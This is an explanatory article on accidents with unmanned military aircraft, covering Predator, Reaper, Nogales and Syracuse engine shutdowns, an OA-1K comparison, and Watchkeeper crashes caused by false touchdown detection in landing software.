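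In November 2000, a Fire Scout, an unmanned Navy helicopter, was hovering at 500 feet when its crew gave the command to land. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its altimeter read two feet. The helicopter descended two feet, and the software concluded that it had landed and shut down the engine. Anyone on board would have noticed that they were still 498 feet up. (Landing software also played a part in crashes of Britain's Watchkeeper.)

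The Global Hawk's crew mostly monitors a flight that planners have already programmed, including the landing. Writing and validating a mission plan took three to five weeks. One aircraft diverted to an alternate airfield and landed safely, but a bug in the planning software had set a taxi speed of 155 knots at that point in the plan. The crew didn't know this and told the aircraft to taxi. It ran off the runway at a turn, and its nose gear collapsed. Ten days of validation were meant to catch such errors. A display of the intended taxi speed would also have given the crew a chance to catch this one.

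### The Predator and the Gray Eagle

In 2009, the Pentagon's departing acquisition chief, John Young, criticised the Air Force for leaving automatic landing out of the Predator's budget even though it had lost a third of the Predators it had ever bought. The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009) contrasted the Air Force, whose pilots were officers trained on manned aircraft, with the Army, which used enlisted specialists with no cockpit experience and let software land the aircraft. The Register also warned that media reports of Young's crash figures conflicted.

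According to Pentagon figures in Route Fifty, the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps. It attributed 36% of those losses to human error, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing. A perfect landing system would therefore have saved only about ten of the 65 aircraft. It would also have prevented some bounced landings that damaged a Predator without destroying it, so Young had a reasonable case for buying one.

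The Army's version of the Predator, first called Sky Warrior and then Gray Eagle, had 54 mishaps from 2011 to 2017, 35 of them Class A, according to C4ISRNET's *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (2018). The article gives or implies flying hours for four of the seven years. If hours in the other three years were in the same range, the Gray Eagle had seven to nine Class A mishaps per 100,000 hours. The Predator's rate was about 15 over its first 200,000 hours, and just under 11 in the last three years of that period. The Gray Eagle's rate was lower, but it was a later version of the same design, and engineers had already had years to find the Predator's faults.

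Landing hardly appears among the causes of the Gray Eagle's Class A mishaps. At least 11 seem to have involved engine problems and seven lost links. In four, the aircraft made movements that nobody had commanded, in three it hit a mountain, and in two it ran out of fuel while holding. A few others were ambiguous, including one described only as a crash landing. One would expect this pattern if automatic landing worked well and the rest of the aircraft was no more reliable than before.

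Automatic landing doesn't help much when the aircraft can't reach its runway. In a Defense News interview carried by C4ISRNET, Major General Frank Tate, the Army's director of aviation, said that equipment failures are particularly difficult in unmanned aircraft because nobody is on board to take the stick and land the aircraft softly.

### The Reaper after automatic landing

The Air Force later added automatic take-off and landing to the Reaper, partly for safety. According to Bernard's *489th ATKS utilizes new MQ-9 Capability*, the first attack squadron in its wing used the system on 3 August 2021. The system also lets Reapers divert to airfields that have no launch and recovery crew, according to Air Force Reserve Command's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment*.

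Reaper mishaps did not obviously fall afterwards. Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024) counted ten Class A and B Reaper mishaps in fiscal 2023, more than for any other aircraft type. That total is weak evidence about landing because it does not separate automatic landings from manual ones or adjust for hours flown, and one of the ten mishaps began with an engine failure, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Accident investigations are more useful here, and two of them describe much the same problem.

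The first accident happened at Kanoya in Japan on 22 August 2023. The pilot had planned an automatic landing, but the Reaper was too high on its approach, so he took over and landed by hand. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the timing:

| Seconds after touchdown | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal touchdown; the pilot sets the throttle to idle |
| 3 | The radio link to the aircraft fails, and the software applies full power to go around |
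| 12 | The aircraft lifts off |
| 18 | The link returns, and the engine follows the pilot's throttle, still at idle |
| 22 | The aircraft stalls |
| 29 | The pilot selects full throttle and pitches up steeply |
| 33 | The aircraft hits the runway |

The crew had 15 seconds to match the throttle to the software's setting or to switch off the ground antenna, which would have left the software in control. They did neither, despite a loud beep and a red warning. The board named this failure as a cause, alongside the lost link, and found that the pilot's steep pitch-up had made the stall worse. The software returned control to the throttle only because the pilot had been landing by hand. If the automatic landing had continued, the returning link should not have cut the power.

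Switching off the antenna can also be a mistake. After another Reaper crashed on a runway, investigators named the decision to cut the link as the primary cause, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The second accident followed an automatic take-off in Africa on 11 February 2024. The software set full power, but the pilot skipped the checklist step of moving the throttle to match. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident General Atomics MQ-9A Reaper 13-4231, Sunday 11 February 2024*, engine power dropped to the throttle's setting, 0%, when the pilot switched the automation off during the climb. The aircraft hit the ground 23 seconds later, one second after the pilot pushed the throttle forward. Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* attributes the accident to the missed step and the late diagnosis, and adds that the pilot had switched the automation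 off at a lower altitude than intended.

Investigators attributed both crashes largely to the crews, who had missed steps they had been taught. But the design also made the error more likely, because the throttle lever could be at idle while the engine ran at full power, and the mismatch had no effect until control was handed over. On many airliners, the automatic throttle physically moves the levers, so they already match the engine's power when the pilot takes over. A ground station could do the same, or hold the engine's current power until the pilot moved the lever to match it.

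### The Shadow's rising share of human error

Shadow crews have never had to land their aircraft by hand. Even so, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), written for the Army's Combat Readiness Center, attributes 40% of Shadow mishaps in fiscal 2019–2021 to human error, up from 17% in the previous three years. Annual flying hours fell from 77,286 in fiscal 2017 to about 30,700 in fiscal 2021.

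The human-error share of Predator mishaps had risen because the aircraft's equipment improved. Better equipment can't be the main reason the Shadow's share rose from 17% to 40%, because its rate of Class B and C mishaps nearly doubled. Even if the overall mishap rate had stayed level, that rise would mean that human-error mishaps per flight hour more than doubled.

Lost practice is an obvious possible cause of recent errors on the Army's unmanned aircraft. Koch's examples are mostly omissions in setting up a flight. Crews didn't load terrain data, ignored an ice warning, entered lost-link settings incorrectly or launched in the wrong control mode. People who fly less often could easily get worse at this kind of work.

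Other evidence fits less well. By C4ISRNET's figures, the Shadow's flying hours fell from 55,500 in 2014 to about 44,200 in 2015, yet its mishap rate fell from 76 to 36 per 100,000 hours. Gray Eagle hours fell by 30% in fiscal 2021, but the share of its mishaps attributed to human error stayed at around 41%. Koch himself blames weak supervision, poor training and neglected checklists. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had already reported that Army officials, following a 2015 Army review, believed training shortfalls contributed to mishaps. Lost practice probably contributed, but testing this would require hours per operator, which fleet totals don't provide.

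### Automation that corrects a pilot on board

Automation can also catch the errors of a pilot in the cockpit. The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System is meant to prevent crashes in which a disoriented, distracted or unconscious pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The system uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict its path. According to Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe*, it acts when the predicted path touches the terrain, rolling the aircraft upright and pulling up at about 5g until it is clear. It waits this long because fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, and earlier intervention would constantly get in their way. The pilot can end the recovery at any time, whereas the Qantas captain could not stop his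 aircraft from pitching down. The system also depends on the terrain map being correct.

In one case, a student lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre. The system began the recovery, and the student then regained consciousness and pulled harder. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, told Air Combat Command that he couldn't tell at first whether the student or the system had saved the jet. They worked it out afterwards from the cockpit recording.

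The ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since 2014, according to the latest count. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division gave that count when announcing that Israel would install the system, as reported in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The count may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin's own page has the same numbers alongside text that refers to 2020 as the future. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would also fit the system to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

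## Engines shut down from the control station: Nogales 2006 and Syracuse 2020

Years before the Reaper crashes at Kanoya and in Africa, a mismatched lever brought down another Reaper, though this lever controlled the fuel valve, not the throttle. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. The manufacturer, General Atomics, which calls the type the Predator B, supplied the pilots and maintenance staff under contract. At about 0350 on 25 April 2006, the aircraft crashed northwest of Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house, injuring no one.

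*Reining in the UAs* (Werfelman, 2007) described the Nogales crash as the first crash of an unmanned aircraft that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had investigated. The board made 22 safety recommendations.

### One lever with two functions

The crew's ground control station, at an Army airfield in Sierra Vista, Arizona, had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew the aircraft from the first while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. If the first console failed, the pilot could switch control to the second, and the levers there changed function. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to CBP, describes how this affected the condition lever.

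| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Feathers the propeller (turns its blades edge-on to reduce drag) | Closes the iris |

Camera operators typically left the lever in the middle, which was also the setting that stopped the engine. The checklist therefore told the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching, but the equipment did not enforce this step. Carrigan, Long and colleagues, in *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, describe the result as mode confusion, in which a person overlooks the state a system is in and the system then behaves unexpectedly.

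### The repeated lockups

The consoles also sometimes froze. A logbook in the station recorded nine lockups in the three months before the accident, including two just before the aircraft's last take-off. The system did not show the pilot what had failed or how much of the console still worked. CBP and General Atomics accepted the lockups as routine and cleared them by switching the power off and on.

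On the afternoon before the crash, the first console could not connect to the aircraft. The manufacturer's support staff had never seen this problem and advised the avionics technician to swap the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both consoles then connected, and the aircraft took off nearly two hours late. According to Werfelman, the technician swapped the cards instead of replacing one because CBP had very few spare parts. The NTSB objected that such a swap may simply move an unresolved fault to the backup console.

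Maintenance staff had noticed the fault many times but never diagnosed it. If a console locked up in flight, the pilot had to switch to the second one, so the aircraft's safety depended on the pilot doing this correctly, perhaps in a hurry and in the middle of the night.

### From the frozen screen to the cut link

The pilot who took over at 0300 was poorly prepared to switch between consoles. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) lists 519 hours of experience on the original Predator, which has no condition lever to match between consoles, and 27 hours on the Predator B. His training records listed no specific instruction in switching consoles, and no Predator B simulator existed. A CBP official who was still in training had approved him verbally, on condition that an instructor was present in the station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the ramp.

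Shortly after the pilot took over, a screen on the first console went blank and then came back frozen. He told the Border Patrol agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station. CBP's procedures called for the avionics technician to act as co-pilot and help with the checklist, but the technician did not. The pilot switched control without using the checklist, later saying he had been in a hurry. The condition lever on the second console was in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel.

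The pilot noticed that the aircraft was not holding its altitude, but not that the engine had stopped. The first console normally showed engine readings on the main display and turned them red when they fell too low. The second console did not usually show them there, because the camera operator did not need them. A lower screen did show the readings, but among several other highlighted warnings that were not ordered by urgency.

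An alarm also sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard it and thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. He may well have been right, because with the engine stopped, the aircraft was running on its battery and had switched off the satellite equipment to save power. But he did not notice that the engine had stopped.

According to the technician, the pilot then said that the second console had frozen too, but the pilot recalled only that it was hard to tell. The suspicion was reasonable because the first console had just frozen and the second one's main display was probably blank. Recorded data later showed that the second console was working.

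This mistake led the crew to try to fix the problem by cutting the data link. If both consoles had been frozen, that would have been a good response, because the aircraft would have climbed to 15,000 feet and followed its lost-link profile until the crew regained control. With the fuel valve closed, it was about the worst thing they could do, because they needed the link to reopen the valve, which would have taken moving one lever forward.

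The pilot said the decision to cut it was his own, while the technician said he had told the pilot it was necessary. The technician then switched off the ground radio's circuit breaker. A smaller mobile control station had been running nearby throughout the flight, but they turned to it only afterwards.

The instructor arrived soon after the link went down, looked at the controls and said they were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft had descended too low for the station's radio to reach it. It was following its lost-link route but could not climb. The NTSB also criticised the planning of that route.

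### Could the crew have restarted the engine?

The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. With the condition lever forward, the engine normally restarted automatically once the propeller slowed below 1,488 revolutions per minute. But the automatic ignition worked only while the satellite equipment was on, and the aircraft had switched that equipment off because the engine had stopped. Carrigan and colleagues call this a single-point failure that the designers could have anticipated. The aircraft could fly a whole route without a pilot, but its software had no authority to reopen a fuel valve closed by a wrong lever setting.

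The power-saving logic also switched off the transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and altitude to air traffic control. Controllers asked the pilot where the aircraft was, and he didn't know. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, the controllers expected it to follow its usual lost-link route at 15,000 feet. The pilot did not tell them that it had dropped below the altitudes reserved for it, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency. But one controller had closed the airspace down to the ground when the aircraft disappeared from radar.

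Another crew had already recovered from almost the same error. In July 2004, a US Coast Guard crew operating an Altair, a General Atomics aircraft very similar to the Predator B, accidentally cut off the fuel while switching operating positions, then restarted the engine. The NTSB describes the incident in only two sentences and doesn't explain how the crew recognised the problem, so it is unclear whether they had better displays, more training or more luck. Their recovery shows that a crew on the ground could sometimes notice, diagnose and correct this failure in time.

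The manufacturer and operators also had 21 months after the Altair incident to change the design or warn other crews. The successful restart may have made them less likely to do so, because it left no wreckage and no accident to investigate. Yet the 2004 crew's recovery had already shown much of what investigators had to rediscover in 2006.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the Nogales crash as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the lockups, the maintenance and CBP's weak supervision as contributing factors. The formal finding does not include the lever's double function, although the board criticised it in its letter and, in its first recommendation, called for modifications to prevent accidental shutdowns. Carrigan and colleagues put more weight on the design. They argue that more training would not be enough, because people make mistakes.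 In their view, the station should warn the pilot and block the switch when the levers don't match.

### Syracuse, fourteen years later

Such a block was proposed after Nogales. In October 2007 the NTSB reported that it could not judge the change, because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details. Consoles had continued to lock up in the meantime. In November 2006, one froze during an experimental flight of another CBP Predator B. The pilot brought the aircraft back, but a camera fault altered the view during the landing and the pilot steered off the side of the runway.

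The proposed block would have prevented the Nogales shutdown, but it applied only when control switched from one console to another. A pilot could still close the fuel valve by moving the lever on the console already controlling the aircraft.

A contractor-operated Air Force Reaper had its engine shut down from the control station in the Seychelles in April 2012. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that the operator had shut off the fuel with the condition lever soon after take-off. The crew tried to land but never finished extending the landing gear, and the aircraft crashed into the Indian Ocean. The investigators classed both errors as causes. They listed the operator's limited recent practice at launches, fixation on one task, and poor cross-checking between the two crew members as contributing factors.

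On 25 June 2020, another Reaper had just taken off from Syracuse, New York. At about 150 feet, its pilot meant to move the flap lever but pulled the condition lever. The aircraft hit the ground 21 seconds after it lost power. The Air Force's investigation named the layout of the controls as a contributing factor, because the two levers were next to each other and had no markings, colours or guard.

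In those 21 seconds, the crew would have had to notice the loss of power, realise which lever had caused it, and restart a turboprop engine. Someone on board would have felt the thrust disappear and might have gained a second or two, but that probably wouldn't have been enough at such a low height. Designers had a better chance of preventing the crash much earlier, when they chose the levers and their positions.

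The Seychelles and Syracuse accidents show that the crew of an Air Force aircraft could still shut down its engine by accident, which was what the NTSB's recommendation broadly aimed to prevent. Neither accident involved a switch between consoles, so they can't show whether the proposed block was ever installed or worked. The NTSB had sent 17 of its recommendations to CBP and the other five to the FAA, but none to the Air Force, which flew many more Reapers than CBP.

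A pilot needs a way to cut off the fuel quickly, for instance if the engine catches fire, so designers can't remove the lever. They can put a guard over it or add a gate that the pilot has to move it around. On the Reaper they could also use software, because the lever's position reaches the aircraft as an electronic command. The station could require a second action before closing the fuel valve at low altitude, but this would briefly delay the shutoff in a real fire.

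In a crewed aircraft, a pilot can still shut down an engine by accident when the lever has a stop gate. The U.S. Department of the Interior (2017) described a flight on which turbulence pushed the pilot's hand down and forced the condition lever around its gate into the cutoff position. The pilot kept control and moved the lever forward again, but the engine did not restart. Turbulence cannot jolt a pilot at a console on the ground, so remote control removes at least this cause of accidental shutdown.

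### The same mistake with two people on board

If distance was the main problem, a crew on board should have coped much better with an accidental fuel shutoff. The loss of an OA-1K Skyraider II near Oklahoma City on 23 October 2025 is a useful comparison. The aircraft, a single-engined special operations type based on a crop duster, carried a student pilot in the front seat and a civilian instructor behind him.

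The student was new to the OA-1K but had flown more than 2,300 hours on the U-28, a reconnaissance aircraft. Several hundred of those hours were as an instructor, according to *An Air Force special operations prop plane crashed* (White, 2026). During a routine check 2,300 feet above the ground, the OA-1K instructor told him to open the valve of a fuel tank in the fuselage. The student turned the emergency fuel shutoff instead, then looked to the other side of the cockpit to deal with an intercom problem.

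According to The Aviationist's *Pilot's Accidental Fuel Shutoff Caused OA-1K Skyraider II Crash* (2026), the student noticed his mistake four to five seconds later and turned the fuel back on. But the engine was already running down, and restoring the fuel was not enough to restart it. The student also didn't tell the instructor what had happened.

The instructor noticed the loss of power and took control without knowing why the engine had failed. The crew tried to override the fuel control unit, which regulates the engine's fuel supply, then made a distress call and prepared for a forced landing. They skipped the emergency steps for restarting the engine and, if that failed, feathering the propeller so the aircraft could glide farther. The Air Force investigators found that the crew had enough height to try these steps, though the engine might not have restarted.

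The two crew members steered the powerless aircraft to a field and walked away from the landing, but they failed to save it. It hit two utility poles, several road signs and a fence, and AFSOC (2026), the Air Force's special operations command, put the damage to government property at $17.9 million. At Nogales, nobody was steering the Predator B when it came down near the house.

The person in the front seat of the OA-1K had the information needed for the diagnosis all along. Engine and wind noise had made it hard for the student to hear the instructor, and he had not mentioned that problem either. The investigators cited this poor communication as a contributing factor, along with the student's workload and the crew's priorities. A crew on board can hear the engine, but its noise can also stop them from hearing each other.

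The accident also casts doubt on how much markings and colours would have helped at Syracuse. The OA-1K's shutoff handle was red and the tank valve lever was silver. They were about five inches apart, and the pilot had to turn the handle but pull the lever. Scanlon (2026), in *Pilot shut off fuel supply, leading to October 2025 Skyraider II crash*, points to a likely reason for the confusion. The student had flown 34.1 of his 37.3 hours on the type in an earlier variant with a smaller power lever. In the variant he flew that day, a larger power lever partly hid the silver lever and left the red handle in plain view. The investigators did not recommend changing the layout.

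### Console faults and missing sensations

One crewed accident can't show whether fuel shutoffs are more or less common with a pilot on board. That would require counts of flights and near misses on comparable aircraft. But the OA-1K accident makes it hard to blame the pilot's distance from the aircraft for the basic slip of moving the wrong control. Designers could fix most of the faults at Nogales and Syracuse without putting anyone on board.

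| Problem | With a crew on board | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One lever works the iris or the fuel valve | Unlikely, as engine levers normally keep one function | Block the switch of consoles until the levers match |
| The fuel lever is beside the flap lever, with no guard | Possible | A guard, a gate or a second action |
| The second console's main display has no engine readings | Unlikely, as engine instruments stay in place | Show the readings on whichever console is flying |
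| Every fault has the same warning tone | Possible, but the crew also hear and feel the engine | A separate tone for engine failure |
| The crew can't hear or feel the engine stop | Does not arise | Alarms can replace only part of this |

The last row shows the real disadvantage of remote flight. A pilot on board the Predator B would very probably have noticed within seconds that the engine had stopped, because the sound, vibration and thrust would all have changed. The remote pilot had to infer a problem from the aircraft's falling altitude.

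Even here, the console could have supplied much of the information that a pilot on board would have got from physical sensations. Engine failure is among the most predictable emergencies, and the aircraft already measured the engine's temperature and torque. The designers only had to display those readings clearly and give the failure its own alarm. Physical sensations matter more for unforeseen faults like the one on Qantas 72.

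Pilots on board can also fail to diagnose an engine problem from what they hear and feel. The OA-1K's instructor knew that the engine had lost power and still misjudged the cause. On another crewed training flight, which the NTSB investigated, the instructor took about two and a half minutes to recognise that the engine had flamed out. The aircraft was less than 100 feet up when he called for a restart. It hit trees about three seconds later, when the engine had only begun to respond. If the manoeuvre already called for low power, the failure may have made little difference to what he heard and felt.

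Distance also mattered at Nogales because it let the crew disconnect themselves from the aircraft, which they did because of a wrong diagnosis. The OA-1K's crew also made a wrong diagnosis, but they could use their controls all the way to the ground. If the Predator B's crew had left the link on a little longer, the instructor could have pushed the lever forward as soon as he saw that it was in the wrong position. The engine still might not have restarted, because the satellite equipment that its automatic ignition needed was already off.

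## Five British Watchkeeper crashes, 2014 to 2018

The crew of a Watchkeeper, the British Army's reconnaissance aircraft, send commands from screens and a few dedicated keys, and a computer on the aircraft works the controls from take-off to landing. The pilot has no throttle or fuel lever to mistake for another control. The Ministry of Defence ordered 54 Watchkeepers, and five of them crashed between October 2014 and June 2018. In three of the crashes, the computer wrongly determined whether the aircraft was on the ground, and the crew had given a command that stopped the aircraft from flying another approach.

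Automatic landing had a mixed record in US fleets, where crews mostly had trouble when they took over from the software or handed control back to it. Watchkeeper's crews never took over, but they changed what the software was allowed to do without being able to see what it was doing.

### Commands instead of controls

Watchkeeper is 6.5 metres long, has a wingspan of almost 11 metres and weighs up to 500 kilograms. Thales UK was the main contractor, and Elbit Systems, an Israeli company, designed the aircraft. Their joint venture, UAV Tactical Systems (UTacS), built it and supplied civilian crews at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016), the investigation of the second crash, gives the fullest public account of how the aircraft flies.

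The pilot and a payload operator, who works the camera and radar, sit side by side in a 20-foot container. They give the aircraft a route or a command such as "land". A computer on the ground checks the command, for example to make sure the route clears the terrain, and sends it over the data link. On board, the vehicle management system computer moves the control surfaces and the throttle. This computer has two sides, so that one can take over if the other fails. The pilot can abort a landing or cut the engine with a key, but has no control for raising the nose directly.

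### How the aircraft lands itself

A small radar beside the runway normally guides the landing, and the aircraft can use satellite positioning (GPS) if the radar fails. The landing stages are the same either way.

| Stage | Where it begins | What the management computer does |
|---|---|---|
| Connect point | The last waypoint of the route home | Lowers the flaps, slows from 65 to about 55 knots, switches on two laser altimeters and joins a three-degree slope |
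| Final approach point | At least 1,200 m from touchdown | Holds the slope, and aborts if the aircraft strays too far from it |
| Underrun point | 500 to 2,000 m from touchdown | Compares the laser altimeters with each other and with the other height readings, then corrects the height |
| Semi-flare | 7 m above the runway | Halves the slope and lines the aircraft up with the runway |
| Ground-touch window | 1 m above the runway | Begins testing for a touchdown |
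| Ground contact | After touchdown | Pushes the nose down so that the nose wheel can steer, and idles the engine |

Watchkeeper has no wheel brakes. A hook under the aircraft catches a cable laid across the runway.

A prototype Watchkeeper had a simple switch on the main wheels to detect touchdown. But these switches had sometimes failed on Watchkeeper's predecessor, the Hermes 450, and the ministry wanted Watchkeeper to use rough strips, where damage was more likely, so Thales removed the switch and relied on software. The nose wheel kept its switch, which prevented the crew from firing the targeting laser or transmitting with the radar while the aircraft was on the ground, but the management computer did not use it to decide whether the aircraft had landed.

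Watchkeeper's software combined two measurements to detect a landing. When the main wheels hit the runway, the upward force on the aircraft briefly increases, and the nose then drops until its wheel touches. The software took the change in vertical acceleration from normal gravity, in metres per second squared, and subtracted the rate at which the nose was rising, in degrees per second. If the result stayed above 7 for a tenth of a second, the computer registered a "ground touch".

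Suppose a landing adds 3 to the acceleration and the nose drops at 5 degrees per second. The result is 3 − (−5), or 8, which counts as a touchdown. Now suppose the aircraft is in the air and its nose drops at 12 degrees per second, reducing the acceleration by 4. The result is −4 − (−12), again 8, so the test can't distinguish a landing from a brisk dive. This was tolerable only while the computer applied the test in the last metre above the runway, where no such dive should happen.

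After the first ground touch, the software also allowed for a bounce, labelled "air jump". When the acceleration rose again, the software set the aircraft's state to "on ground" and did not recognise any bounce after that.

The management computer could abort a landing for 20 reasons, including a timeout. If the aircraft was not rolling freely along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the ground-touch window opening, the computer added power and the aircraft climbed away for another attempt. Any abort also reset the state to "in air".

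Crews could disable 12 of the 20 aborts with separate overrides. The names of two overrides were swapped, a known problem, so the one called "altitude deviation" disabled the abort for being too close to the ground. The timeout was one of the eight aborts without a separate override, so a crew could prevent it only with the master override, which disabled all 20 and left only the crew's own abort key working.

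The master override also made the computer ignore both laser altimeters if they failed or disagreed after the underrun point, and open the ground-touch window at 20 metres instead of one. The designers chose this because GPS height might be several metres out, and the aircraft could otherwise reach the runway before the window opened. But the computer then applied its unreliable test over a much longer stretch of flight, with the aborts already switched off.

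### WK031: a wet runway and a gust

The first aircraft to crash, WK031, was on a training flight from West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors* identifies the crew as civilians from UTacS. With thunderstorms forecast, they decided to end the flight after 90 minutes.

According to FlightGlobal, the crew were worried that the laser altimeters would misread over the wet runway and that the computer would then abort the landing. They selected the override for altimeter disagreement, and then the master override. On approach, turbulence produced a combination of movements that the software registered as a touchdown. The computer pushed the nose down to put weight on the front wheel, but the aircraft was still 10 to 15 feet up and dived into the ground.

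The crew's worry about the altimeters was apparently justified. The Defence Safety Authority's later inquiry found that the false touchdown on WK031 occurred in a window that opens at 20 metres only when the lasers fail or disagree. The crew were also right that the aircraft needed to land before the storms arrived. But they were wrong about what the override would do. It suppressed the nuisance they expected, but it also exposed the aircraft to a failure they had no reason to foresee.

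At 55 knots on a three-degree slope, halved for the last seven metres, Watchkeeper takes about 18 seconds to descend from 20 metres and little more than one second to descend from one metre. If the computer kept testing all the way down, as the height of the dive suggests, a gust could have registered as a landing over a period well over ten times as long as the final metre takes.

The crew in the ground station had no chance to correct the error, because a dive from 15 feet lasts only a second or two and their display showed that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash when someone reported it on the control tower's frequency. They then tried to cut the engine, but the data link had been lost and the command had no effect.

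In February 2015 the head of the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, issued safety advice in response to the accident. The Army resumed flying on 18 March. Eight days later Thales gave a presentation on the master override and recommended using it for landings in which another circuit might increase the risk to life. In June the company wrote a technical note on possible modifications. But when the second aircraft crashed in November, the management computer could still register a landing while the aircraft was in the air.

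### WK006: a touchdown at 325 feet

On 2 November 2015, Boscombe Down airfield in Wiltshire was in fog. The captain of WK006 saw this as a good opportunity to show two new operators how the aircraft's radar can produce images through cloud. The pilot had 48 hours of live flying on Watchkeeper and the payload operator had 47. Both had finished their conversion course in October, and the Army was rushing them through further training so they could teach its first regular pilots' course in January.

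The flight went well for four hours. Then the landing radar failed, so the aircraft would have to land by GPS. The crew selected the "altitude deviation" override, as their reference cards instructed for low cloud. Someone had evidently noticed before that cloud beneath the aircraft could set off false ground warnings, and the procedure was to suppress them.

At the connect point, just over 300 feet up, the laser altimeters switched on. Their beams reflected off the cloud, giving height readings of 0.53 and 0.85 metres, which opened the ground-touch window. The proximity abort would have triggered a go-around immediately, but the crew had disabled it, so the timeout triggered the go-around 2.8 seconds later.

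The crew saw the message "land status timeout". It correctly indicated that the aircraft had not completed a landing within the time allowed, but did not show why the timer had started at 300 feet. The crew sent the land command again in case the aircraft had not received it. This made the aircraft turn right, towards the start of the recovery route, and they had to abort manually to bring it back.

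On the second approach, the lasers misread the cloud again, and this time the computer also registered a ground touch and a bounce. The words "air jump" appeared briefly on the screens. The timeout again saved the aircraft.

The crew discussed the aborts with the officer who had authorised the flight, a contractor with 435 hours on the type, and selected the master override. The inquiry reconstructed the third approach from the aircraft's data:

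| Seconds after the connect point | Height | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 362 ft | The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 m, and the ground-touch window opens |
| 1.2 | | The aircraft noses down to join the slope, and the computer registers a ground touch, then a bounce |
| 2.8 | | The timeout occurs, but the override prevents the abort |
| 3.5 | 325 ft | The computer sets the state to "on ground" |
| 39.5 | 136 ft | The lasers fail their check and the computer disqualifies them; the override prevents another abort |
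| 60.3 | 23 ft | The semi-flare begins and gives way at once to the ground-contact stage |
| 60.6 | | The tail surfaces move to push the nose down |
| 62.0 | 0 ft | The aircraft hits the runway, 35 degrees nose down |

The nose-down movement at the connect point was routine. The aircraft had reached that point slightly above the approach slope and pitched down at up to 12 degrees per second to join it. The inquiry noted that operators might reduce the risk by placing waypoints so that the aircraft was already on the slope when it arrived.

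For nearly a minute, the computer flew a normal approach using a height accurate to within a metre, although it had already recorded that the aircraft was on the runway. It never compared the two pieces of information. At 136 feet it rejected the laser readings that had opened the window, but the "on ground" state remained because nothing in the software cancelled it.

The crew had 58 seconds between the false landing and the crash, a long time for these accidents and nearly three times what the Reaper crew had at Syracuse. Pressing the abort key once would have sent WK006 round again and reset its state. But to know they needed to press it, the crew would have had to connect a familiar timeout message and a flash of "air jump" with a specification they had never seen. The landing mode had meanwhile returned to "approach", as anyone would expect at that stage. Once the tail moved, the crew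 had less than two seconds left to act.

The crew were right that the aircraft was in a good position to land and that the computer kept aborting for no valid reason. The computer's reading of the ground was false on all three approaches. Aborting was still the correct response, because the same false reading would also make the aircraft dive. By suppressing the aborts, the crew allowed the fault to continue to that point.

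They also had other options. The aircraft had taken off with fuel for about 14 hours and had used less than five hours' worth. Their duty period ran until about 1900, and nobody's life depended on landing at 1550. They did not discuss waiting for a gap in the cloud, or ask the Met Office whether one was likely. The captain felt some pressure because the landing slot ended at 1600, it would soon be dark, and the launch and recovery team on the airfield had not practised enough at night. But WK006 was the only aircraft due to use the airfield, and the crew knew they could probably get the slot extended.

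The crew in the container knew from their displays that the aircraft was still in the air at 325 feet, as a pilot on board would have known. They could not see that the computer had recorded a landing, and a pilot on board with the same screens and keys could not have seen it either. Being on board would have helped only in the last two seconds, and only if the pilot had a stick to pull and the authority to overrule the computer.

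### What the software was told to do

The inquiry panel named three causal factors (those that led directly to the accident): the use of the laser altimeters at the connect point, the cloud there, and the logic of the management software. The lasers were working, but the aircraft passed the connect point at about 110 metres, beyond their effective range. Their technical manual listed that range as 1 to 30 metres, and the manufacturer, Noptel, gave 50. At 110 metres, the lasers could not have measured the aircraft's true height above the ground.

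The panel concluded that it was "not reasonable to design an 'all weather' system" that used those readings to open a ground-touch window so early. Switching the lasers on to test them was fine, and so was using them lower down, where the computer compared their readings with other measurements.

The panel compared the data with extracts from the software's specification and found that the conditions for a touchdown had been met exactly as written. The software hadn't malfunctioned in the usual sense, but its designers had written a specification that didn't match what they wanted. Testing software against its specification can't expose this kind of error, because the software passes. Someone has to check whether the specification makes sense in cloud, and Elbit's engineers were best placed to do so, years before the flight.

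Watchkeeper's crews had little way to check the logic of the aircraft's computer. Elbit owned the specification, and even the official panel could read it only under the supervision of UTacS and Thales. The panel said that this access, together with extracts in Elbit's accident reports, gave it everything it needed, but it got the access after two aircraft had crashed. The crew's manual had a table of aborts and overrides that explained what each override would prevent, but not what the computer might already have determined by the time the crew used the override.

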